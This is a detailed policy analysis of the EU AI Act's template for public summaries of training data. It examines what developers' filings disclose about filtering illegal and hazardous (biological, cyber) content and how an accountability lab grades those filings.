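A provider can describe its filter in section 3.3, which is optional. The European Commission encourages providers to use this section to report data processing, and measures taken before or after training, when that information matters for rights under EU law. That condition again favours copyright and privacy. But in paragraph 16 of the notice, the Commission allows providers to disclose more than the minimum, and it seems very unlikely to object to an extra paragraph on biosecurity.

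Providers can also use the optional fields to describe material that a model retrieves. Paragraph 13 excludes material that a model only reads while answering a question, such as retrieved documents, unless the model learns from it. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that providers might describe such material voluntarily because it can strongly influence the model's output. Retrieval can give a model information that was filtered out of its training data, so a provider that describes its filter in section 3.3 would do well to mention retrieval there too.

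### How "unwanted" became "illegal"

The template could have asked for more. Before drafting it, the AI Office ran a public consultation on general-purpose models from 30 July to 18 September 2024, which drew over 430 responses. In a background paper, the European AI Office (2024) explained that the consultation would inform both the template and the code of practice. Copyright was prominent from the start, as the questionnaire placed the training summary under the heading "transparency and copyright". The response by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, reproduces the questionnaire's structure.

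Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) had already published a blueprint for the template in *Sufficiently detailed*, on behalf of Open Future, a digital policy organisation, and the Mozilla Foundation. They wanted providers to describe their filtering methods, including the measures that set the cut-off for what enters a dataset, in enough detail for readers to understand the reasons for them. They also wanted providers to explain how processing may have changed the data, and to state whether anyone had conducted an ethical review of the filtering and what the outcome was.

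Their main concerns were copyright, privacy, discrimination and researchers' freedom to test companies' claims. They did not discuss weapons, but their questions would have applied to a biological weapons filter like any other. In a revised blueprint, Open Future (2024) asked what each dataset was for, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. That could have helped readers see which training stages a filter covered.

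The European AI Office presented its own outline to a working group on copyright on 17 January 2025. Its slides, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), include a field called "Removal of unwanted content", where providers would describe the content they deemed unwanted and list the measures they took to avoid or remove it. *European Commission's AI Code Of Practice And Training Data Summary Template* (2025), published the following month by the law firm Jones Day, describes the field in the same way.

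A developer that removes weapons-related biology clearly considers it unwanted, so the January outline would have required it to state what it removed and how. Those are the first two of the seven facts needed to judge a filter. The final template gives the same examples of measures (blacklists, keywords and model-based classifiers) but applies them to different content.

| Subject | Outline, January 2025 | Template, July 2025 |
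|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Number of tokens or bytes | One of three bands, or an approximate size in another unit |
| Size of each type of source | Required for every type, by modality | Not required |
| Public datasets to name | Above 5% of the data in the category | Above 3% of the public data in a modality |
| Removed material | Whatever the provider deemed unwanted | Content that is illegal under EU law |
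| Account of the removal | List of measures | General description of measures |

The campaigners had a different objection to the word "unwanted". Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), written with Mozilla, objects that providers could decide for themselves what was unwanted, which gave them too much discretion and everyone else too little legal certainty. It also asks for more information about filtering methods, so that outsiders can better assess how providers try to prevent harmful outputs. In the final template, the Commission removed the discretion by using a legal category, but this also removed most of the information about filtering.

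The Commission did not explain the change in its notice. Industry resistance and the complaint about discretion may have contributed. "Illegal" also fits better with the Commission's principle that providers owe specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. The Commission took account of comments from 111 stakeholders after the consultation, so any single explanation is a guess.

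The campaigners did better on public datasets. Open Future had warned that a provider could split Common Crawl by language or web address to keep each piece under the 5% threshold. In the final version, the Commission lowered the threshold and told providers to measure each dataset without splitting it.

### The trade-secret argument

The European AI Office's slides also summarise both sides of the dispute. Companies opposed disclosing individual works, exact proportions and "specific data treatment processes", a phrase broad enough to include filtering. Rightsholders and campaign groups wanted a list of every work and, for synthetic data, the provider's "data-cleaning standards". The AI Office's compromise was to disclose "the ingredients but not the secret recipe", and filtering is clearly part of the recipe.

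In paragraphs 17 to 22 of the notice, the European Commission applies this idea to each type of source. It asks for little about licensed data, since the rightsholders already know what they agreed to, and for more about public datasets, since they are not secret. For scraped data, it asks for a summary list of domains. It does not ask for the exact mix of sources. Paragraph 18 protects the "precise manner" of curation, which gives a provider a good reason to withhold its classifier's threshold but a weaker one to withhold the fact that a filter exists.

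There is also some doubt whether such details are trade secrets. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) is an earlier reply to the industry's position that providers' secrets needed protection "at all costs". It lists the three conditions in EU law: the information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Open Future argues that publicly available cleaning and filtering tools fail the first condition, and that a summary of secret data does not automatically meet the second. It also points out that EU or national law may require companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest.

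This reply is fairly strong when applied to hazardous data. AI companies compete to find the text that makes a model more capable, and a description of a weapons filter reveals little about which text does so. The description might save a competitor the work of designing its own filter, but the public would probably welcome that.

The companies have a point about detailed figures. Labelled examples are expensive to produce, and a table showing how much a filter removed from each source would help a competitor estimate the mix of sources. Neither objection applies to a short statement of which subject was filtered out, which training stages the filter covered and what share of all documents it removed.

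### Could disclosure help an attacker?

Companies also objected on safety grounds. Three days before the AI Office presented its outline, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include leading AI developers, launched a rival template. Its first principle, according to CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025), is that transparency measures "may not compromise AI model safety", trade secrets or confidential business information. The AI Office's slides record an industry warning that too much detail could create "security vulnerabilities".

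Neither document explains how this would happen, but with hazardous data it could happen in several ways. An attacker could use a list of the removed documents as a reading list. The list would also help anyone who wanted to retrain a filtered model on the missing material, and filtering is hard to undo largely because that material is difficult to collect. Someone who knew the filter's search terms and threshold could write hazardous text that gets past it and post the text where crawlers will find it. And if a provider reported that its filter had low recall, or that it had no filter, attackers would know to try its model.

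The closest reply again comes from the trade-secrets debate, where Open Future observes that a summary does not let others reconstruct the data. The same is true for misuse, as long as the summary is general. Suppose a provider wrote that it had removed research on making viruses more dangerous, that this was 2% of its scientific text, and that the filter covered every stage of training. An attacker could do nothing with that. They would not need the summary to choose a model either, because anyone with access to a model can test its knowledge by asking it questions.

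O'Brien and his co-authors published their filter's design and code, which suggests they thought even fairly detailed disclosure was worth the risk. But they used a stand-in for dangerous text, and a company whose filter is based on actual dangerous text would have better reasons for caution. The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep the removed documents, the search terms and the exact threshold private. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a general description. Section 3.2 already requires such a description for terrorist content, a category that includes instructions for making weapons.

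## Who has filed a public summary, and how complete are the filings?

By 2 December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 public summaries, including at least one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab could find none. The lab grades the summaries too, and the large developers mostly get middling grades for how much they disclose and lower ones for how useful the information is.

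### From five summaries to 80

Blankvoort and colleagues, two of whom work at the lab, first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. By 12 January 2026 they had five documents to grade. Four were clearly public summaries: Hugging Face's for SmolLM3, the Swiss AI Initiative's for Apertus, Bria AI's for Bria 3.2, and one for Bielik from SpeakLeash, an open Polish project. The fifth was a "data summary card" that Microsoft posted with its Phi-4 model. It roughly followed the template but didn't mention the AI Act. They graded it anyway because anyone looking for a summary there would take it for one.

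In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries. Shortly before enforcement began, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* (Maynard) counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers, now including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI had last updated its GPT-5.5 summary on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.5* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026).

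Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were still missing from Maynard's list. Several large developers then filed summaries dated late July, just before enforcement began on 2 August. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, including ones from all three companies. The lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also filed.

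The 80 summaries come from only 28 providers, and Microsoft filed a quarter of them. Some of Microsoft's summaries cover models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which it released in 2023 and which would not need a summary before August 2027, if at all.

### Why so late?

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were working to understand the requirements, while Mistral did not reply. Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* says the companies' official reasons are technical complexity and an inability to trace every source precisely.

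The second reason is weak, because the template doesn't ask for every source. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that developers could not tell how to measure the size of scraped content, or whether to work out the top 10% of domains separately for text, images and other types of content or for all of them together. This confusion might explain why a list of domains is late or missing, but it hardly explains why a whole summary is missing.

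The Commission may have added to the uncertainty. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January that the Commission was still assessing whether newer models had to comply immediately.

Open Future, which had helped write a blueprint for the template, suggested in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that providers were stalling, each waiting for another to publish the first fully compliant summary. Blankvoort and his co-authors likewise presumed that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

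Maynard offers a more charitable explanation, that most of the companies that hadn't filed were relying on the longer deadline for older models. But that deadline doesn't apply to his main example of a flagship model without a summary, Anthropic's Fable 5. It launched in 2026, so its summary was due the day it reached the EU market.

The dates partly support the critics. The number of filings rose from five in January to 39 in the first week of enforcement, though small teams had filled in the form much earlier. But small teams often have less to report, and OpenAI, Google and Meta filed before the Commission could fine them.

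### Which models still lack a summary?

Google has the most gaps, with 14 of the 46 models. They include several of its smaller Gemini Flash models, the video generator Veo 3.1 and four robotics models. Anthropic has six, and OpenAI, IBM and the German image company Black Forest Labs have four each. IBM appears not to have filed any summaries. OpenAI's four are GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, the video generator Sora 2 and GPT-OSS, its open-weight model.

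The lab calls this list preliminary, and inclusion does not prove a breach. The researchers had to judge themselves whether each model is general-purpose, is on the EU market and probably passed the training compute threshold. Google might well argue that a model for controlling robots isn't general-purpose.

A single summary can also cover several models. Google files one for each model family, and the AI Accountability Lab complains that this hides differences in how Google trained the models. OpenAI filed for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Sol. The lab concedes that OpenAI might not have to file a second summary if it built Sol on Luna, unless the two differ significantly. But in August the lab said it intended to treat such cases as separate models in future. This may explain part of the rise in missing summaries, from 20 in August to 46 in December.

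Version numbers can also make it unclear which deadline applies. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that a provider might present a new "4.5" or "3.1" release as an update to an older model, and so claim the 2027 deadline. The six Claude models for which Anthropic has not filed a summary are numbered 4.1 to 4.6. The company may regard them as updates to Claude 4, which it released in May 2025, although it did file for versions 4.7 and 4.8.

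In other respects the list is probably too short. The lab noted in August that Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei had recently released models, yet none of them appears on either list in December. Later in August, the AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The lab's two lists name only 32 companies in total, and at least 12 had already filed by then. Many of the companies that received questions must therefore be missing from both lists, unless the AI Office also wrote to companies whose summaries it found not detailed enough.

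### Nobody keeps a register

All these counts depend on what people could find, because there is no central list. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for phrases such as "public summary of training content", tried AI search tools, and then went through model repositories, legal pages and technical reports by hand. They have asked the AI Office to set up a single portal.

The summaries were no easier to find after the large companies had filed. In August the AI Accountability Lab said it had found the Google, Anthropic and Mistral pages by accident. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

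The filings also vary in format. Maynard found PDFs from Google, Meta and OpenAI and a plain text file from Microsoft. Hugging Face had published its summary as an interactive web page, so he had to extract the answers from the page's source code. His list omits Bria AI, whose summary Blankvoort and his co-authors had graded months earlier. If someone collecting the filings can miss one, an author or a biosecurity researcher looking for a single model's summary could easily conclude that it doesn't exist.

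### How the lab grades a summary

In *Methodology*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out the 242 checks they apply to each filing. The checks fall into eight parts. One covers the document itself, such as whether it is easy to find, and the other seven follow the template, from general information to data processing.

For each check, an evaluator gives a mark of 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. The mark is then multiplied by a weight between 1 and 25, according to how much the researchers think the information matters. Whether a date has the right format carries a weight of 1. The list of scraped domains has four checks with a weight of 25 each. A percentage score is then:

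- Score = points earned ÷ points available × 100

Both figures exclude checks that do not apply to a model. For example, a provider that used no synthetic data is not marked down for leaving the synthetic data details blank.

Each summary gets two such scores. Transparency combines the checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while usefulness combines those on accessibility and comprehension. The lab converts the scores into letter grades. A score of 95% or more is an A+, the minimum for a C+ is 60%, the minimum for a D+ is 40%, and anything below 25% is an F.

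The researchers acknowledge that the weights are their own judgement, and they had not tested the framework with providers, rightsholders or the AI Office when they published it. One person scored the first five summaries and a second checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, though independent scoring by two people would have been a stronger check.

### The range of grades

Pleias, a French company that trains models on openly licensed data, ranks highest, with an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. Ten of the 64 summaries graded so far have at least a B+ on both. These come from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI, Hugging Face and Domyn. None of the leading laboratories is in this group. The table shows where selected developers stood on 2 December 2026. Its counts of summaries include some that have not yet been graded.

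| Developer | Summaries found | Models listed as missing one | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | 0 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Black Forest Labs | 1 | 4 | B | C |
| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | C+ and C | C |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | C+ and C | D+ |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | C | C |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | C+ to D | C to F |
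| IBM | 0 | 4 | – | – |

Microsoft's Phi-4 card has the lowest grades, a D and an F, though Microsoft's newer models do better. Blankvoort and colleagues found whole sections missing, including the one on user data. Where the card should have stated whether Microsoft used public data, it had a sentence about complying with laws on personal information. But Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so a public summary isn't due until August 2027.

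The large developers tend to lose points for the same few things. Most name Common Crawl without stating which of its dated snapshots they used, so readers can't work out which web pages went into the model. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Vague wording is also common. For example, Anthropic states that "some data" was collected up to a certain date.

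Part of the gap in grades between large and small developers comes from how they get their data. Bria AI trains only on licensed material, about which the template requires little detail. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative ran no crawlers for their models, so they got full marks for scraped data by answering "no". A company that scrapes the web must answer the most heavily weighted questions in the framework, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean that it put less effort into the form than a company with an A.

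### What a grade does not measure

A high score for data processing, the part of the summary that includes section 3.2 on illegal content, is easy to misread. The AI Accountability Lab gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary 67.6% for transparency (C+) and 47.5% for usefulness (D+), but 90.0% and 57.1% for data processing alone.

Under the published weights, the transparency checks for data processing carry 75 points when the optional fields are excluded. OpenAI earned 67.5 of them, or 90%. It lost the other 7.5 because it wrote that its measures to remove illegal content "may include" certain steps, which earned only half marks for completeness.

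However, 36 of those 75 points are for correctness, and OpenAI received all of them. Blankvoort and colleagues explain that, for now, they assume an answer is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. They can't see OpenAI's training data or run its filters, so nearly half of the available points were for accuracy that nobody had tested. Without the correctness checks, the score would be 31.5 out of 39, or about 81%.

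The usefulness score for this part depends mostly on copyright. OpenAI lost 36 of the 84 available points because it did not describe how it uses datasets with opt-out mechanisms or how it keeps up with requests from rightsholders. Neither the lost points nor the remaining ones provide any information about hazardous data.

None of the 242 checks covers hazardous-data filtering, which is to be expected because the template doesn't cover it either. One check, worth 15 points, follows the template's instructions in requiring that the answer in section 3.2 contain nothing about "data selection practices". If an evaluator decided that removing lawful virology papers was a selection practice, a provider could lose those points for describing such a filter there.

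The optional section 3.3 is a safer place for such a description, but the three checks on it are worth one point each. Blankvoort and colleagues wrote that they would count optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers who volunteer more information. But the figures for GPT-5.5's data processing add up only if the optional fields there did not count, so OpenAI seems to have lost no points by leaving them blank.

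## What do the large developers' filings say about filtering?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft all report some kind of filtering in their public summaries. But in ten filings dated between 2 July and 2 September 2026, none of the six names biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber material among what it removed, or gives an amount removed or an error rate. Microsoft's description of cyber data it deliberately added is the most specific passage about a hazardous subject.

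The companies were probably free to omit hazardous-data filtering from their filings, because the template's questions cover only illegal content. Their answers still show how much developers volunteer when given a general question and a blank text box.

### Six answers about illegal content

The answers to section 3.2, on removing illegal content, are short. Microsoft's has 13 words and Google's, the longest, has about 50.

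OpenAI gives the fullest account of its methods. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company screens its data for content that is illegal under EU law, and that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching and model-based classifiers. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of each file with those of files already known to be illegal. It is good at finding copies of known abuse images. It could also find a copy of a known terrorist manual, but a developer needs keyword rules or a classifier to find the same instructions in different words.

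OpenAI is the only developer to mention hash-matching, but its list of methods is not very informative. Keywords and model-based classifiers are two of the three examples in the template's instructions, and "automated filtering" could describe almost any program that deletes files. The word "may" also means that OpenAI doesn't commit to having used any particular method on Astra's data. Perhaps its lawyers chose this wording so that the answer would be true whichever methods were used.

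Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) gives the least detail, stating only that "Microsoft follows applicable laws and best practices to avoid or remove illegal content". The box is meant for a description of measures, but this sentence describes none. Every company has to follow the applicable laws, so the only new information is the reference to best practices, which Microsoft does not identify. Microsoft might run a classifier over every document or just avoid a few notorious websites.

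xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives an answer similar to OpenAI's, but firmer. It says xAI's measures "include" filtering, keyword rules and model-based classifiers, without the qualifier "may". xAI also aims to remove content that "may be illegal". This is a more realistic target than content that is illegal, because no classifier can settle a question of law.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". These could be four separate systems or four steps in a single system, in which a classifier scores each document and the software blocks those above a threshold. Anthropic doesn't say which, and it doesn't name any kind of illegal content.

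Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its Muse Spark model lists cleaning, filtering, summarisation and ratings as general ways of curating data. It then states that Meta takes "proactive measures" to keep illegal content out, but doesn't specify what those measures are or whether they include any of the listed methods.

Only Google gives examples of what it removes. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, reports "safety filtering" and says the process "may involve" removing irrelevant or harmful content, such as pornographic content, violent content and content that breaks laws on child sexual abuse material.

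Google's answer is the most useful of the six for anyone interested in hazardous data because it uses the box on illegal content to describe the removal of pornographic and violent material, much of which is lawful in the EU. Google could have named weapons-related biology in the same sentence but did not. "Harmful content" might include such biology, though none of the examples suggests that it does.

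Google has also used firmer wording outside its EU filing. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* contains almost the same passage, except that the process "involves, on a case-by-case basis" the filtering that the filing says it "may involve". A charitable explanation is that the model card describes one model, while the filing covers Gemini 3 Pro and later members of its family, seven of which Google lists by name, and the filtering may have differed between them. If so, readers can't tell from the filing which models had which filter.

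### The filings side by side

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) also lists summaries for Mistral Large 3, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. The table marks these four "not opened", which implies nothing about their contents. "Not stated" means that the filing could be inspected but does not contain the fact.

| Filing | Content said to be removed | Biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber material named as removed | Method named | Training stages covered | Amount removed | Error rate | Optional section 3.3 |
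|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 | Illegal content; some personal information; some piracy sites; unspecified "safety" filtering | Not stated | "May include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching, classifiers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "N/A" |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | Illegal content | Not stated | Filtering, scoring, moderation, blocking | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Not applicable" |
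| Google: Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 | "May involve" irrelevant or harmful content, including pornographic, violent and child abuse material | Not stated | "Safety filtering" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Blank |
| Meta: Muse Spark | Illegal content | Not stated | Cleaning, filtering, summarisation, ratings | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "N/A" |
| xAI: Grok 4.5 | Content that may be illegal; some personal information; unspecified "safety" filtering | Not stated | Filtering, keyword rules, classifiers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Blank |
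| Microsoft: MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Illegal content; breaches of its Responsible AI policies; piracy sites; "safety-sensitive" user prompts | Not stated (cyber tasks added) | Not stated | Post-training, for user prompts only | Not stated | Not stated | Two yes/no answers |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | Not opened | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral: Large 3 | Not opened | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon: Nova 2 Lite | Not opened | – | – | – | – | – | – |
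| DeepSeek: V4 | Not opened | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A little is known about two of the four. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* describes Mistral's summaries for its smaller Ministral 3 models as "largely identical" and less detailed than the template requires. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) reports that Amazon last updated its filing on 27 July 2026, within a week of enforcement.

The columns for amounts and error rates are empty because no developer gives either figure for any filter, including those for personal information and illegal content. The gap therefore isn't specific to hazardous data. The template doesn't call for these figures, and developers that say little about their abuse-image filters are unlikely to be singling out their weapons filters for secrecy.

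The size bands in section 1.3 are too wide to distinguish the models' training sets by size. Maynard reports in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark all fall in the top band for text, images, audio and video. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has only three billion parameters, is in the same band for text.

### What does "filtered for safety" mean?

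Developers describe the types of content in their training data in section 1.3. That section has no question about filtering, but OpenAI and xAI mention it there. Both write that they curated and filtered their text for "quality and safety", and they make similar statements about images, audio and video. OpenAI repeats the point in section 2.1, on public datasets, and in section 2.3, on the pages it crawled.

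These statements matter because they aren't limited to illegal content. On a natural reading, OpenAI's sentence in section 1.3 also covers the whole text mixture, including synthetic data and material from partners. If "safety" included weapons-related biology, the claim would be very broad.

The filings don't settle whether it does. A company could use the word for a filter that removes gore, racial abuse, or papers on dangerous viruses. Even the much narrower phrase "filtered for biothreat knowledge" would accurately describe several quite different filters in the experiments by O'Brien and his co-authors. Google is the only developer to give examples of what its safety filtering removes, and none of them involve mass harm. This is weak evidence of what OpenAI or xAI mean by the word, but it is a reason not to assume that they mean hazardous data.

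Microsoft similarly describes its public datasets as "safety-filtered" and says it excluded crawled content that breaks its Responsible AI policies. The filing doesn't specify which policies apply or what they prohibit. Anthropic and Meta don't use the word "safety" to describe their filtering.

The AI Accountability Lab complained in August that some providers used their summaries for marketing claims or "virtue signalling" instead of giving the information requested. It didn't name the providers in that passage. Google's statement that its safety filtering is in line with its "commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly" seems a fair example, since Google praises the filter without describing it.

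The developers can be specific about what they exclude, but no statement about safety in any of the ten filings is as clear as Microsoft's statement about piracy. OpenAI and Microsoft both refer to a list of websites notorious for counterfeiting and piracy, which the Office of the United States Trade Representative publishes. OpenAI uses the list "as a signal" when deciding which sites to exclude. Microsoft states that its training data do not include the listed domains, so anyone can look up the list and see what Microsoft claims to have left out.

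The difference probably reflects the companies' worry about lawsuits. Copyright holders sue, and the template has a separate section on copyright, but nobody has a legal claim against a developer for describing its weapons filter vaguely.

### What did the question about public datasets produce?

Of the template's questions, the one in section 2.1 about how a provider selected parts of large public datasets was the most likely to reveal a hazardous-data filter, but the answers contain almost nothing about one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all name Common Crawl, and none of them sets out a general approach to choosing pages from it. OpenAI comes closest, explaining in the optional comments that it applies opt-out signals to public web datasets and uses the piracy list to exclude some sites. In the field for its smaller public datasets, it lists quality filtering, deduplication (removing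 repeated documents) and safety filtering. Microsoft writes "English and multilingual" in brackets after Common Crawl and mentions safety filtering in the next field.

Google, Meta and xAI name no large public dataset, so readers can hardly ask how they selected data from one. Google writes that its public datasets cover sectors "such as educational, government, legal, and research". The research sector presumably includes biology, but the description would be true whether Google kept all of that biology or removed the dangerous part.

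The same applies to science in the other filings. OpenAI lists "scientific and technical content" among its public datasets, and academic, research and patent repositories among the main sites it crawled. xAI mentions "certain scientific text", and Google says some of its private datasets cover scientific reasoning. These answers confirm that the models learned from a good deal of science, but they don't show which science the developers removed.

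### Microsoft's cyber model

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a model for finding and fixing security flaws in software. Microsoft built it by giving an earlier coding model additional training in cybersecurity. Its filing is worth reading closely because hazardous-data filtering is meant to reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, but Microsoft wanted this model to know about them.

In section 1.3, Microsoft writes that the added data cover vulnerability scanning, "proof-of-concept generation" and the repair of flaws. A proof of concept is code that shows a flaw can be exploited. Defenders need such code to tell serious flaws from harmless ones, but attackers can use the same skill to break in. Microsoft says it chose the cyber data because general-purpose datasets contain too few examples of this kind of work. It also says that it generated some of the tasks artificially and added the data during post-training.

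Microsoft's filing gives the subject of the data, the training stage, how the company obtained some of the data and why it used it. Microsoft apparently saw no danger in disclosing these facts, and no trade secret worth protecting, when the data was a selling point. Similar facts about removed data would answer several questions readers have about a filter.

A statement about removed data would carry little risk if it were as general as Microsoft's, because it would not identify a single document. A more detailed one might point an attacker to gaps worth filling. From "We trained the model on proof-of-concept code", an attacker learns only that the model is good at security, which is already clear from its name.

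The phrase "safety-filtered" in Microsoft's filing can also be misleading. Microsoft applies it to the public datasets and crawled pages, and added the cyber tasks separately, so the filing doesn't contradict itself. But someone who read only section 2.1 might conclude that Microsoft had kept dangerous skills away from the model, when it had taught the model one of them for a defensible purpose.

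Microsoft is the only one of the six to say which training stage a safety filter applied to. It used prompts from users of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, in this model's post-training, and reports that it first removed "safety-sensitive content" from the prompts, but doesn't define the term. It also reports using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, to help label its training data and classify it by quality. The template doesn't require providers to report the use of AI models to clean data, yet Microsoft disclosed it while giving the least detailed answer of the six to section 3.2.

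### How removed material could return

The filings give more information about how filtered knowledge could get back into a model, because the template includes direct questions about synthetic data and user data.

OpenAI names the models that generated training data for its newer ones. GPT-6 Astra was trained partly on text generated by GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 as a source of training data for GPT-5.5 as well. If OpenAI introduced a strict biology filter with Astra, text from an older model trained on the removed material might still contain some of that knowledge. Filtering the synthetic text could prevent this, and OpenAI's general statement about filtering for safety may cover such a step.

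OpenAI also uses specialised models to produce data for subjects in which "specialized training data is comparatively scarce". Filtering out hazardous data makes text on hazardous subjects scarce, so this practice could refill the gaps. There is no particular reason to think it does, but OpenAI doesn't state in the filing whether it excludes those subjects.

Anthropic is vaguer about synthetic data. It lists types of model, such as language models and speech-to-text models, but does not name specific ones. It adds that some of the data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. Meta refers to "a collection of generative AI models". Neither answer lets a reader trace the data back to the models that generated it.

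Hazardous material can also enter the training data through conversations with users. People ask chatbots about weapons, and a chat log may contain material that a filter removed from web pages. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all report training on users' chats or other interactions, within the limits of their privacy terms. In their sections on user data, which for OpenAI includes data from products such as ChatGPT, xAI and OpenAI mention filtering to reduce personal information but don't mention filtering for dangerous content. Microsoft's removal of "safety-sensitive content" from prompts is the only measure in these sections that sounds relevant, though whether it is depends on what the phrase means.

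Anthropic also trained Opus 5 on printed material ("acquired physical texts"), which does not pass through the controls on a web crawler. Its answer in section 3.2 refers to the whole training corpus, so its measures against illegal content presumably apply to books too, but they would not exclude a microbiology textbook, which is legal.

In the copyright section of its filing, Google explains that web publishers can control whether it uses their pages for "grounding", which means letting Gemini consult web content while it answers a question. Google mentions grounding only to describe publishers' rights, but it is one of the few details in these documents that would help a biosecurity researcher judge whether a filter would remain effective.

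### The same sentences for different models

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives the same answer to section 3.2, word for word, as the company's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The statements about safety filtering also match, apart from the model's name. OpenAI released the three models between December 2025 and September 2026.

OpenAI updated other facts in the form for each model but left the sentences on filtering unchanged. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the amount of video moved up a size band. The start of the crawling period is "approximately 2018" for the two older models and March 2013 for Astra. The models used to generate synthetic data also change each time.

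The filters may not have changed in those nine months. But the sentences are so general that OpenAI could have completely rebuilt its filters, or added one for biology, without having to change the wording. Readers can't tell from the filings which happened.

Google's reuse is harder to defend. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemma 4 gives the same answer to section 3.2 as the filing for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini runs on Google's own servers, where the company can refuse dangerous requests and block users. Gemma is an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain, so filtering the data is one of the few protections that might last. Readers therefore have more need to know about Gemma's filter than about Gemini's, but the two filings give them the same information. According to the Gemma filing, the Gemini 3 family generated some of Gemma's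 training data, so a gap in Gemini's filtering could affect both models.

Some wording even appears in more than one company's filings. In July, xAI described its languages with the same sentence that OpenAI uses, which includes the phrase "multilingual, with strong English coverage". In August, xAI, by then renamed SpacexAI, published a second version of the Grok 4.5 summary to cover Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned successor. This version, *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), adds that some public datasets were "subject to preprocessing such as quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training". The same 13 words appear in OpenAI's filing for GPT-5.5, dated two weeks earlier.

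SpacexAI may have copied its rival's sentence, or the two companies may have relied on the same advisers. Either way, the sentence fits both companies equally well, so it gives no details specific to either one's filter.

### Do later filings say more?

The second Grok filing is the best test because it is a revised account of largely the same training data. It is noticeably longer, and some of the additions are informative. SpacexAI filled in the field on smaller public datasets, which xAI had left blank in July, and added the piracy list, more detail on licensed images and the name of a model, Grok 4.3, that generated synthetic data.

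Most of the additions concern copyright or the sources of the data. The only one about safety filtering is the shared sentence on preprocessing. SpacexAI changed only the company's name in section 3.2, and section 3.3 is still blank.

OpenAI's September filing for Astra adds nothing on filtering to its filings from late July. AIAL gives one of Anthropic's later filings, for Claude Haiku 5.5, a C+ for transparency, compared with a C for the Opus 5 filing. Each grade covers the whole document, so the higher grade doesn't show whether the answer on filtering improved.

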